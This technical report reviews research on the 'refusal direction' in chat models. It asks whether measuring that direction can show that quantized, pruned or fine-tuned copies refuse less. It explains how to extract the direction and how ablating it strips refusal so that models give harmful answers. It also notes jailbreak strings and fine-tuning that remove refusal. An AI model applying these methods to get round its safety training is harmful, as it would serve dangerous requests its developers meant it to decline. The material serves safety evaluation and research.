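# The refusal direction in chat models, and whether probing it shows that a compressed or fine-tuned copy has become less safe

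## Background: refusal, activations and modified copies of a model

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, which means declining them instead of carrying them out. A model such as Llama or Qwen first learns to continue text and then to follow instructions. During that later training, it also learns to answer a request for help with a burglary with a sentence like "I can't help with that." *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this behaviour in 13 openly available chat models to one direction in the models' internal activations, the refusal direction. The finding suggests that one could infer whether a compressed or further trained copy of a model still refuses by measuring its activations along that direction, which takes little compute. Judging such a check requires knowing what an activation is, where in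 the prompt researchers measure it, and what compression and further training do to a model.

### From a request to the first word of the answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Studies of refusal often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the answer doesn't depend on random sampling.

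Between the input and those probabilities lie the layers, 24 of them in the smallest model that Arditi and colleagues examined and 80 in the largest. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this running vector, of which there is one per token. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector by itself. For the token at position *i*, leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer does this:

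x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer adds along a direction stays there until another layer cancels it. Later layers can therefore use it, and a researcher who knows the direction can measure it.

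The formula also shows that attention at position *i* uses only tokens 1 to *i*. The information an activation can contain therefore depends on the position at which it is read.

Before a user's request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, which is fixed text that marks who is speaking. In Llama 3, a header naming the user comes before the request, and an end-of-turn marker, a header naming the assistant, and a blank line come after it. Llama 2 has a shorter template, with little more than a closing tag after the request. The model begins its answer after this closing text.

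Two positions in this sequence matter for refusal. The request's last token (the word "bank" in "provide instructions on how to rob a bank") is the first position where the activation can depend on the whole request. At the template's last token, the model computes the first token of its answer. The template tokens are the same for every request, so if two requests produce different activations at the template's last token, the difference comes from the requests through attention. The activation at the request's last token also depends on the word at that position.

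Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the two positions carry different information. They looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the request's last token, the activations for answered harmful requests lay closer to those for the other harmful requests. At the template's last token, they lay closer to those for answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the activations group by content at the end of the request and by whether the model is about to answer or refuse at the end of the template, though the paper describes this as a tendency of clusters, not a clean split.

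The first token of a chat model's reply often shows whether it will refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that each model family opens its refusals with only a few phrases, such as "I cannot" in Gemma and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" in Qwen.

### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

A direction in the residual stream is a vector for which only the orientation matters. In two dimensions, for example, the direction (3, 4) has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation onto this direction is 0.6 times the activation's first number plus 0.8 times its second. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, and ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same orientation).

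| Activation | Length | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| (−2, 4) | 4.47 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| (4, −3) | 5.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Doubling an activation, as from the first row to the second, doubles its projection but does not change its cosine. The first and third rows have equal projections but quite different cosines. A change to a model can therefore alter one of these numbers without altering the other, and a study that reports only one may miss the change.

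Cosine similarity can also compare two directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the direction that best reads harmfulness and the one that reads refusal have a cosine of 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. Such a large angle is less striking in a space of a few thousand dimensions than it would be in two, because two random vectors in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. Since 0.16 is well outside that range, the two directions are probably related, but only weakly.

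### Quantization

A model's weights are the numbers its layers multiply activations by, and developers usually publish them at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them at lower precision so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale, and sometimes an offset, for each group. In the variant with an offset, each restored weight is the scale times a whole number from 0 to 15, plus the offset (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

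Suppose a group holds the six weights in the table below, which run from −0.70 to 0.80. Fifteen steps must cover this range of 1.50, so the scale is 0.10, and the offset is −0.70. The weight −0.32 is 0.38 above the offset, or 3.8 steps. The software rounds this to 4 steps, which gives −0.30.

| Weight | Code | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | 4 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
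| −0.06 | 6 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.27 | 10 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Each rounding error is at most half a step, here 0.05, but the combined effect depends on the input. If all six inputs to these weights are 1, the errors add up to zero and the output is 0.10 before and after rounding. If the third and fourth inputs are −1 instead, the errors add up to 0.10 and the output changes from 0.00 to 0.10. The same copy can therefore respond to one request as the original model does and to another differently.

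Outliers are the main problem. If the largest weight had been 8.00, one step would have been 0.58, and the weights −0.32, −0.06 and 0.11 would all have been rounded to −0.12. Small groups limit this damage to the weights in the same group as the outlier, but they require storing more scales. The default 4-bit format in Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, uses groups of 64 and takes 4.5 bits per weight, including scales and offsets. With groups of 32, it takes 5 bits. Adding a bit to each weight's code cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter, by the standard approximation that Kurt uses.

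Several methods and formats recur in the literature on refusal:

- Round-to-nearest does what the table shows, and treats each weight without regard to the others.
- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, first finds the few channels of weights that meet the largest activations, scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, so that the weights that matter most lose less.
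- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a layer column by column and after each step adjusts the weights still to come, so that they offset the error just made.
- GGUF is a file format, the one that the program llama.cpp reads, and it holds a whole family of schemes: older ones with blocks of 32 weights, and "K-quants" such as Q4_K_M, which split super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and usually compress the scales as well.

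These names don't all refer to the same kind of thing. In Kaya's experiments, AWQ, GPTQ and round-to-nearest all write the same 4-bit format and differ only in the values they store in it. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) reports that llama.cpp's own tools have adopted techniques from AWQ and GPTQ. "A 4-bit copy" is therefore a loose description, because two 4-bit copies of one model can have quite different errors.

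These errors have little effect on standard benchmark scores. Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which takes up 15.0 GiB uncompressed and has a mean score of 69.5 over five benchmarks. The 8-bit version (7.9 GiB) scored 69.4 and the Q4_K_M version (4.6 GiB) scored 69.2. Only the smallest 3-bit version (3.4 GiB) scored clearly lower, at 65.5. The benchmarks test mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

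### Pruning, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them, usually by setting them to zero. The simplest rule drops the weights of smallest magnitude, which in the group above would be −0.06 and 0.11. Other variants remove entire neurons, attention heads or layers. Pruning and quantization are closely related. Frantar and colleagues built GPTQ on a procedure that generalises Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning framework from 1993, and took from it the idea of adjusting the remaining weights to make up for a loss. In both cases the person making the copy wants it to behave exactly like the original, and any change in refusal is unintended.

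Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is meant to change the model's behaviour. It continues training on new examples, such as a company's customer dialogues or a set of medical questions, and each step adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more probable. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. The new examples usually have nothing to do with safety, so any loss of refusal is then unintended, as it is with compression. Someone who wants to remove refusal can fine-tune on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

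LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a correction to it, the product of a tall, thin matrix *B* and a short, wide matrix *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 16, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, needs only 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of that. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used this rank on the attention weights, and 200 training steps of eight examples each were enough to change how some models answer harmful requests.

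### Testing one model and running another

Developers evaluate the original model, the full-precision chat model produced by safety training, but many users run a modified copy. Kaya writes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people check the copy's capability if they check anything. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes the same habit of screening compressed models for quality first and for safety later or never. Audits that test refusal in such copies differ on how much it changes, and even on whether it rises or falls.

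The obvious remedy is to give every copy harmful requests and read the answers, but this is slow. Cao and colleagues assessed 138 fine-tuned models with 288 harmful requests each, which makes nearly 40,000 answers of up to 128 tokens, and two other language models had to label them all. Reading the activations takes far less computation. The software runs the model once over the prompt, records the activation at one of the two positions and stops before the model generates an answer, so there is nothing to label. The method requires access to the model's activations, but anyone who can quantize or fine-tune a model on their own machine already has that.

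Projecting a copy's activations onto the refusal direction is a useful shortcut only if the projection tracks how often the copy refuses. If it fell in every copy that refuses less, and only in those, it could replace thousands of test answers. If it also fell in copies that refuse as often as before, it would raise false alarms. A projection that stayed the same while refusal collapsed would be worse than no check, because it would make a less safe copy look safe.

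### Two ways for refusal to weaken

Even a perfect count of refusals doesn't explain why a modified model refuses less. Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on how to rob a bank, and it refused. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the model began its reply with "1. Plan the heist". After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refused. Neither training set contained anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable.

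The Alpaca copy may refuse less because its activations no longer separate a request to rob a bank from a request to bake a cake. Or its activations may still separate the two, and the copy refuses less anyway. The refusal rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose that two copies each answer 40 of 100 harmful requests, so both have a refusal rate of 60 per cent. In one copy, the activations at the request's last token might no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while in the other the two kinds of request remain as far apart there as in the original model.

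Even an unmodified model can fail to refuse harmful requests while its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, suppress the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. They also pushed the activations of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction, then asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests when asked to respond to them. The experiment shows that a deliberate intervention can separate a model's judgment of harm from its refusal, but it doesn't show which of the two weakens when someone quantizes, prunes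 or fine-tunes the model.

The answer affects how to repair the copy. If the copy has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, it needs training that restores it. If the distinction is still present in the copy's activations, more examples of harmful requests would teach it a distinction it already has, and the repair has to address how those activations lead to the first word of the response.

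## Finding the refusal direction and testing that it controls refusal

Measuring a copy along the refusal direction requires first finding that direction in the original model. Arditi and colleagues compare the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce to get a large set of candidate directions. They then use fresh requests to pick the candidate with the most control over refusal. This selection takes about an hour for a 72-billion-parameter model and less for smaller ones.

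### From 256 requests to one vector

The training set has 128 harmful requests, a random sample from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. A typical harmful request asks for a virus that destroys data on a computer, and a typical harmless one asks for two benefits of going to college. The software runs the model on each request and records the activation at every layer, at each template token after the request. For every combination of layer and position it then computes the difference in means:

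r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to a single request. If activations vary along a direction unrelated to harm, such as one for cooking, the difference between two means of 128 requests each varies only an eighth as much as a single activation does, because √(1/128 + 1/128) = 1/8. But averaging cannot cancel a consistent difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests were longer on average, r would partly encode length, and a candidate might separate the two sets without influencing refusal.

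Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues use 32 more harmful requests, from a collection called HarmBench, and 32 more harmless ones from Alpaca. They don't generate answers at this stage. Because each model family opens its refusals with only a few phrases, they add up the probabilities of the matching first tokens (for Llama 3, only the token "I") and call the sum P. Their refusal metric is the log-odds of P:

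refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 0.5, about 4.6 when P is 0.99, and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. Each candidate receives three scores:

- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful requests while the software removes the candidate from the activations.
- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless requests while the software adds the candidate.
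- The KL score measures side effects. It compares the model's first-token probabilities on harmless requests with and without the removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The selected direction is the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those with an induce score above 0, a KL score below 0.1 and a layer in the first 80 per cent of the model. The layer limit excludes directions close to the output, which may simply represent the word "I". Removing such a direction would prevent the model from writing "I cannot" without affecting the processing that leads to a refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the layer limit leaves 26 layers and 130 candidates.

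| Model | Position, counted from the template's end | Layer | Bypass score | Induce score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5th from last | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 5th from last | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2 70B | last | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 7B | last | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Yi 34B | last | 37 of 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
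| Qwen 72B | last | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |

The selected vector came from the template's last token in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the end-of-turn marker, four tokens earlier. The layer also varied, from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. The scores therefore validate a direction only at the layer and token position it came from in that model. They don't validate a check that reads a copy's activations at a different layer or position. The strength of the effect also varied. Adding the vector to Llama-3 70B raised the refusal metric on harmless requests only just above zero, which corresponds to a refusal probability of roughly one half.

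### A worked example

Suppose that activations had three dimensions and the training set held only two requests of each kind.

| Request | Activation | Projection onto r̂ | After ablation | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 3, 6) | 6.6 | (5, −0.96, 0.72) | |
| Harmful 2 | (1, 5, 4) | 6.2 | (1, 1.28, −0.96) | |
| Harmless 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 1.2 | (4, 1.28, −0.96) | (4, 5, 4) |
| Harmless 2 | (2, 0, 2) | 1.6 | (2, −0.96, 0.72) | (2, 3, 6) |

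The harmful mean is (3, 4, 5) and the harmless mean is (3, 1, 1), so their difference is r = (0, 3, 4). The first component of r is 0 because the first dimension has the same average in both groups, even though it varies a good deal from request to request. Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along this unit vector:

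x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the projection. For the first harmful request it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6, so the software subtracts 6.6 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 3.96, 5.28). The result has a projection of zero, and everything at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues do this at every token and in every layer, after both the attention step and the MLP, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, since a model that still refuses without it does not need it.

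Activation addition tests sufficiency. The software adds the whole vector r, at full length, to the activations of a harmless request:

x′ = x + r

Adding the vector moves the first harmless request's projection from 1.2 to 6.2, which is where the harmful requests lie. The addition applies to all tokens but only in the layer that r came from, because the residual stream carries the vector to later layers. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the added vector was enough to cause the refusal.

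Subtracting r also stops refusal, but it does more damage than ablation. It would move the first harmful request from 6.6 to 1.6, among the harmless ones, and the first harmless request from 1.2 to −3.8, where there are no requests from the training set. Arditi and colleagues compared the two interventions on Llama-3 8B, and each cut refusals to 1 per cent. They also measured the model's loss on its own answers to harmless requests. Loss is higher when the model predicts text less well, and it was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

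### What happened in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. None of the requests had been used to find or select the direction. They scored each answer twice. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained one of 12 phrases such as "I cannot", and as safe if Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, labelled it safe. Ablation reduced Llama-3 8B's refusals from 95 to one and its safe answers from 97 to 15. Refusal fell in the same way across all 13 open-weight models tested, which range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

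The two scores measure different things. The ablated model gave one refusal and 15 safe answers, so at least 14 of its safe answers contained no refusal phrase. One benchmark request asks for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, and Llama-3 70B without its refusal direction replied that no such evidence exists.

Adding the vector, by contrast, made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. Without it, they had answered most of the 100 tested. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

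Removing the direction could stop a model from refusing simply by damaging it, so Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on the models without the direction. On ARC, a set of school science questions, no score moved by more than 1.1 points. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, 11 of the 13 models stayed within one point, and on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, 12 stayed within 1.6. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which the researchers suggest are close to the topics models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the version without the direction offered reasons for the secrecy.

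Without the direction, Llama-3 8B would still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat that sentence, so removing the direction did not simply block certain words.

Whether a model needs the refusal direction to refuse can depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that software can place before the user's request. Llama 2's default system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. On 159 HarmBench requests, Llama-2 70B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent with no system prompt, but only 4.4 per cent with the default one. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen models, even when Arditi and colleagues gave them Llama's. So at least in Llama 2, explicit instructions can keep a model from complying after the direction is removed. Comparing an original model with a copy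 therefore makes sense only if both run under the same system prompt.

### Why an intervention shows more than a correlation

A classifier that perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests shows that the model's activations contain the difference, but not that the model uses it to refuse. The two sets of requests differ in topic, style and phrasing, and the classifier could rely on any of these. Ablation, which removes the direction from the activations, tests whether refusal depends on it. If the direction were only correlated with refusal, as the length of a request might be, the model would still refuse after ablation.

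A check on a modified copy only reads the projection, so it also matters whether the reading falls when something other than an intervention on the direction reduces refusal. Two experiments suggest that it can. In one, which tested a single string on a single model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refuses and appended a string of characters that gets the model to answer them. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the last token dropped to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high.

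The other experiment, in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), changed only the format of questions from a test of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B usually refuses some of these questions when they are open-ended, but almost never refuses them when they are multiple-choice. At layer 11, the often-refused questions had a cosine with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when open-ended and under 0.04 when multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 of harmless controls. In Qwen3-8B the difference had the same sign but was close to zero, and the comparison rested on only 67 refused questions.

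Shifting activations partway along the refusal direction also seems to have a proportionate effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used the original procedure to find the refusal direction in six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. They then added other vectors to the activations, each meant to strengthen a trait such as sycophancy or openness, and measured how compliance with harmful requests changed under a simple jailbreak. The more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more compliance rose. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance in its effect on compliance, but in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained almost none. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction shrank its effect, which supports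 the view that this part helps cause the change in compliance.

All these results come from unmodified models. Adding r causes a refusal only because later layers respond to it, and quantization or fine-tuning changes those layers too. A copy could keep a normal projection onto r and still refuse less because its later layers respond differently.

### How far to trust the extracted direction

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that their extraction method relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) criticise one of these heuristics, which selects a direction using the first tokens of the model's answers. It counts an answer that begins "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses one that begins "Here's why I cannot help". How much this matters depends on the model and the requests. Epifantsev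 and colleagues examined some 36,000 open-ended answers from Llama-3.1-8B and found that 99.5 per cent of refusals and only 1.7 per cent of other answers began with "I". The shortcut is therefore quite accurate for that model, at least on hazardous-knowledge questions.

Siu and colleagues also ran the original selection procedure on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and it found no usable vector for Gemma-2-27B. That model's activations for harmful and harmless requests are unusually similar, which may explain the failure. Their own method compares activations instead of outputs. It chooses the candidate vector that makes activations for harmful requests most similar to those for harmless ones when removed, and does the reverse when added. This method generally did about as well as the original, but it also failed on Gemma-2-27B, where removing the chosen vector produced no compliance with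 harmful requests.

It is harder to establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The procedure cannot easily separate these possibilities, because the harmful requests in the training set are also the ones that the model refuses. Siu and colleagues separated them in one experiment by extracting the direction while a system prompt made the models refuse every request, including the harmless ones. The difference in means then had to come mainly from the content of the requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the resulting vector still led to harmful answers on 84 per cent of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-72B the figure was 17 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when the system prompt affected only the selection step. The same procedure may therefore pick up mostly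 harm in one model and depend much more on refusal in another.

Evidence from base models, which have had no chat or safety training, is also mixed. Arditi and colleagues projected the activations of four base models onto the directions from the corresponding chat models. Harmful requests already differed from harmless ones along these directions, although base models don't refuse, so they concluded that safety training makes use of an existing representation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extracted a direction from the base version of OLMo-3-7B and found that its cosine similarity with the chat model's direction was only 0.155. The paper calls the refusal direction largely a product of later training. Both findings can be true, because a base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests can differ along the chat model's direction even if they differ mostly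 along others. Other work distinguishes harmfulness from refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions that have similar effects when added.

### Replications on newer models

The original 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In these models, the template's last token comes before the reasoning, so whether the model will refuse may still be undecided at that point.

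Both tests nevertheless worked on Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the model answered 91 per cent of JailbreakBench requests after the direction was ablated and 1 per cent of Alpaca requests after it was added. Epifantsev and colleagues confirmed both effects in Llama-3.1-8B.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, obtained weaker results with four reasoning models. They contrasted requests a model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered, and extracted one direction from the template tokens and another from the reasoning text. The test used 24 requests that all four models always refuse. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). The table gives the mean score after ablation.

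| Model | Direction from the template | Direction from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation increased harmful compliance in every model, but most still fell far short of full compliance. It also typically reduced performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 per cent, much more than in the original study. For the first model in the table, the result varied threefold depending on where Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted the direction.

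Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested that model on 100 harmful requests that it always refuses. They subtracted a difference-in-means vector from the template tokens and varied the reasoning. The model complied with 39 per cent of the requests when it kept its original reasoning and rewrote only the answer, 70 per cent when it had no reasoning, and 94 per cent when it wrote new reasoning under the intervention. When they inserted this new reasoning into the unmodified model, it complied with 48 per cent. Refusal therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, and a measurement taken before the reasoning starts cannot capture that part. The 94 per cent is much higher than the 0.29 that Yamaguchi and colleagues found with a template direction in the same model. The two studies differ in the training contrast, the intervention and the scoring, so how well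 a direction appears to work depends partly on these choices.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a small test showing that written reasoning can also reverse GPT-OSS-20B's decision. When the reasoning opened with text that made the request look harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When it opened with text that excused the request, the model answered six of ten harmful requests that it otherwise always refused. In the same paper, ablating the refusal direction lowered OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero, but this is a weak test because the model refused so rarely to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation had the side effect of lowering accuracy at moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75.

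*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors and finds no uniform change in how well refusal withstands ablation. Differences in architecture complicate the comparison, because four of the eight models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which leaves direction-based removal incomplete.

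## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The extraction procedure returns one vector because its selection step keeps only one candidate. Its success shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal off, but not how many others would also work. If a single direction carried the whole refusal signal, compression could not weaken that signal without lowering the projection onto that direction. If several directions each carry part of the signal, compression may damage one and leave the projection onto another unchanged, so a check that measures only the second would miss the damage.

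### The case for one direction, and where its zero lies

The main evidence for a single direction is the ablation result in 13 models. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, put the idea to a stricter test. Ablation sets every projection to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". In the worked example of the previous section, however, harmless requests have an average projection of 1.4, so ablation pushes even harmless requests below their usual level. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the harmless average. With m for the mean activation on harmless requests, the corrected edit is:

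x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx) + r̂ (r̂ᵀm) + αr

Setting α to 0 moves every activation's component along r̂ to the harmless average (1.4 in the example), and setting α to 1 moves it to the harmful average (6.4).

After this edit, harmful and harmless requests have exactly the same component along r̂. If refusal depended on nothing else, the model would refuse both kinds equally often. Llama-3 8B came close to this, but only when Marshall and colleagues set α outside the range from 0 to 1, at −0.5 or 1.5. At 0 and 1, refusal still depended somewhat on the request. For some of the other nine models, no method gave full control over refusal. The researchers suspect either that the extracted vector is flawed or that removing it leaves some information about refusal behind. Under either explanation, refusal could still involve other directions.

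The constant mattered most in a model built on RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made the model write strings of digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced a fluent, compliant answer. A projection onto the refusal direction therefore means little on its own, and anyone measuring it in a modified copy also needs the copy's projections on harmless requests.

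### Searching for more directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They searched by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations, starting from a random vector and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a three-part loss. The loss is low if the model answers harmful requests when the vector is ablated, refuses harmless ones when it is added, and responds to harmless requests as before when it is ablated.

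The optimised vectors stopped refusal about as well as difference-in-means vectors and did less damage. Ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised vector lowered it to 56.7. The difference-in-means vector apparently includes some components that are unnecessary for refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

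r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another and every direction in the set controls refusal. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal vector would weaken refusal. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. During training, the software draws random directions from the cone and applies the three-part loss to each of them as well as to the basis vectors.

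Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the weakest directions in the sample became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

### Perpendicular directions are not always independent

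A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism. Removing one of two perpendicular directions at a given layer doesn't change the projection onto the other at that layer, but it can change it in later layers, which compute nonlinear functions of the whole residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on 128 harmful requests, using the difference in means and a refusal direction they had found perpendicular to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

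They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged in every layer. Adding this condition to the loss still produced several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the directions found before it. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but all worked clearly better than random vectors.

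Removing these directions together gives the best evidence that they act through different mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, harmful compliance rose with each additional direction removed, and with four or more removed it was higher than after ablating the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar increase, which suggests that those vectors are versions of the same direction.

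However, the choice of targets biases the search. The researchers generated the target answers by ablating the difference-in-means vector in the same models, and the target refusals by adding it. All the directions were therefore optimised to reproduce the effects of that one vector. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

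### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, such as when a question lacks necessary information or asks for something the model cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's limits, two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

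In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety and policy directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete questions or missing abilities.

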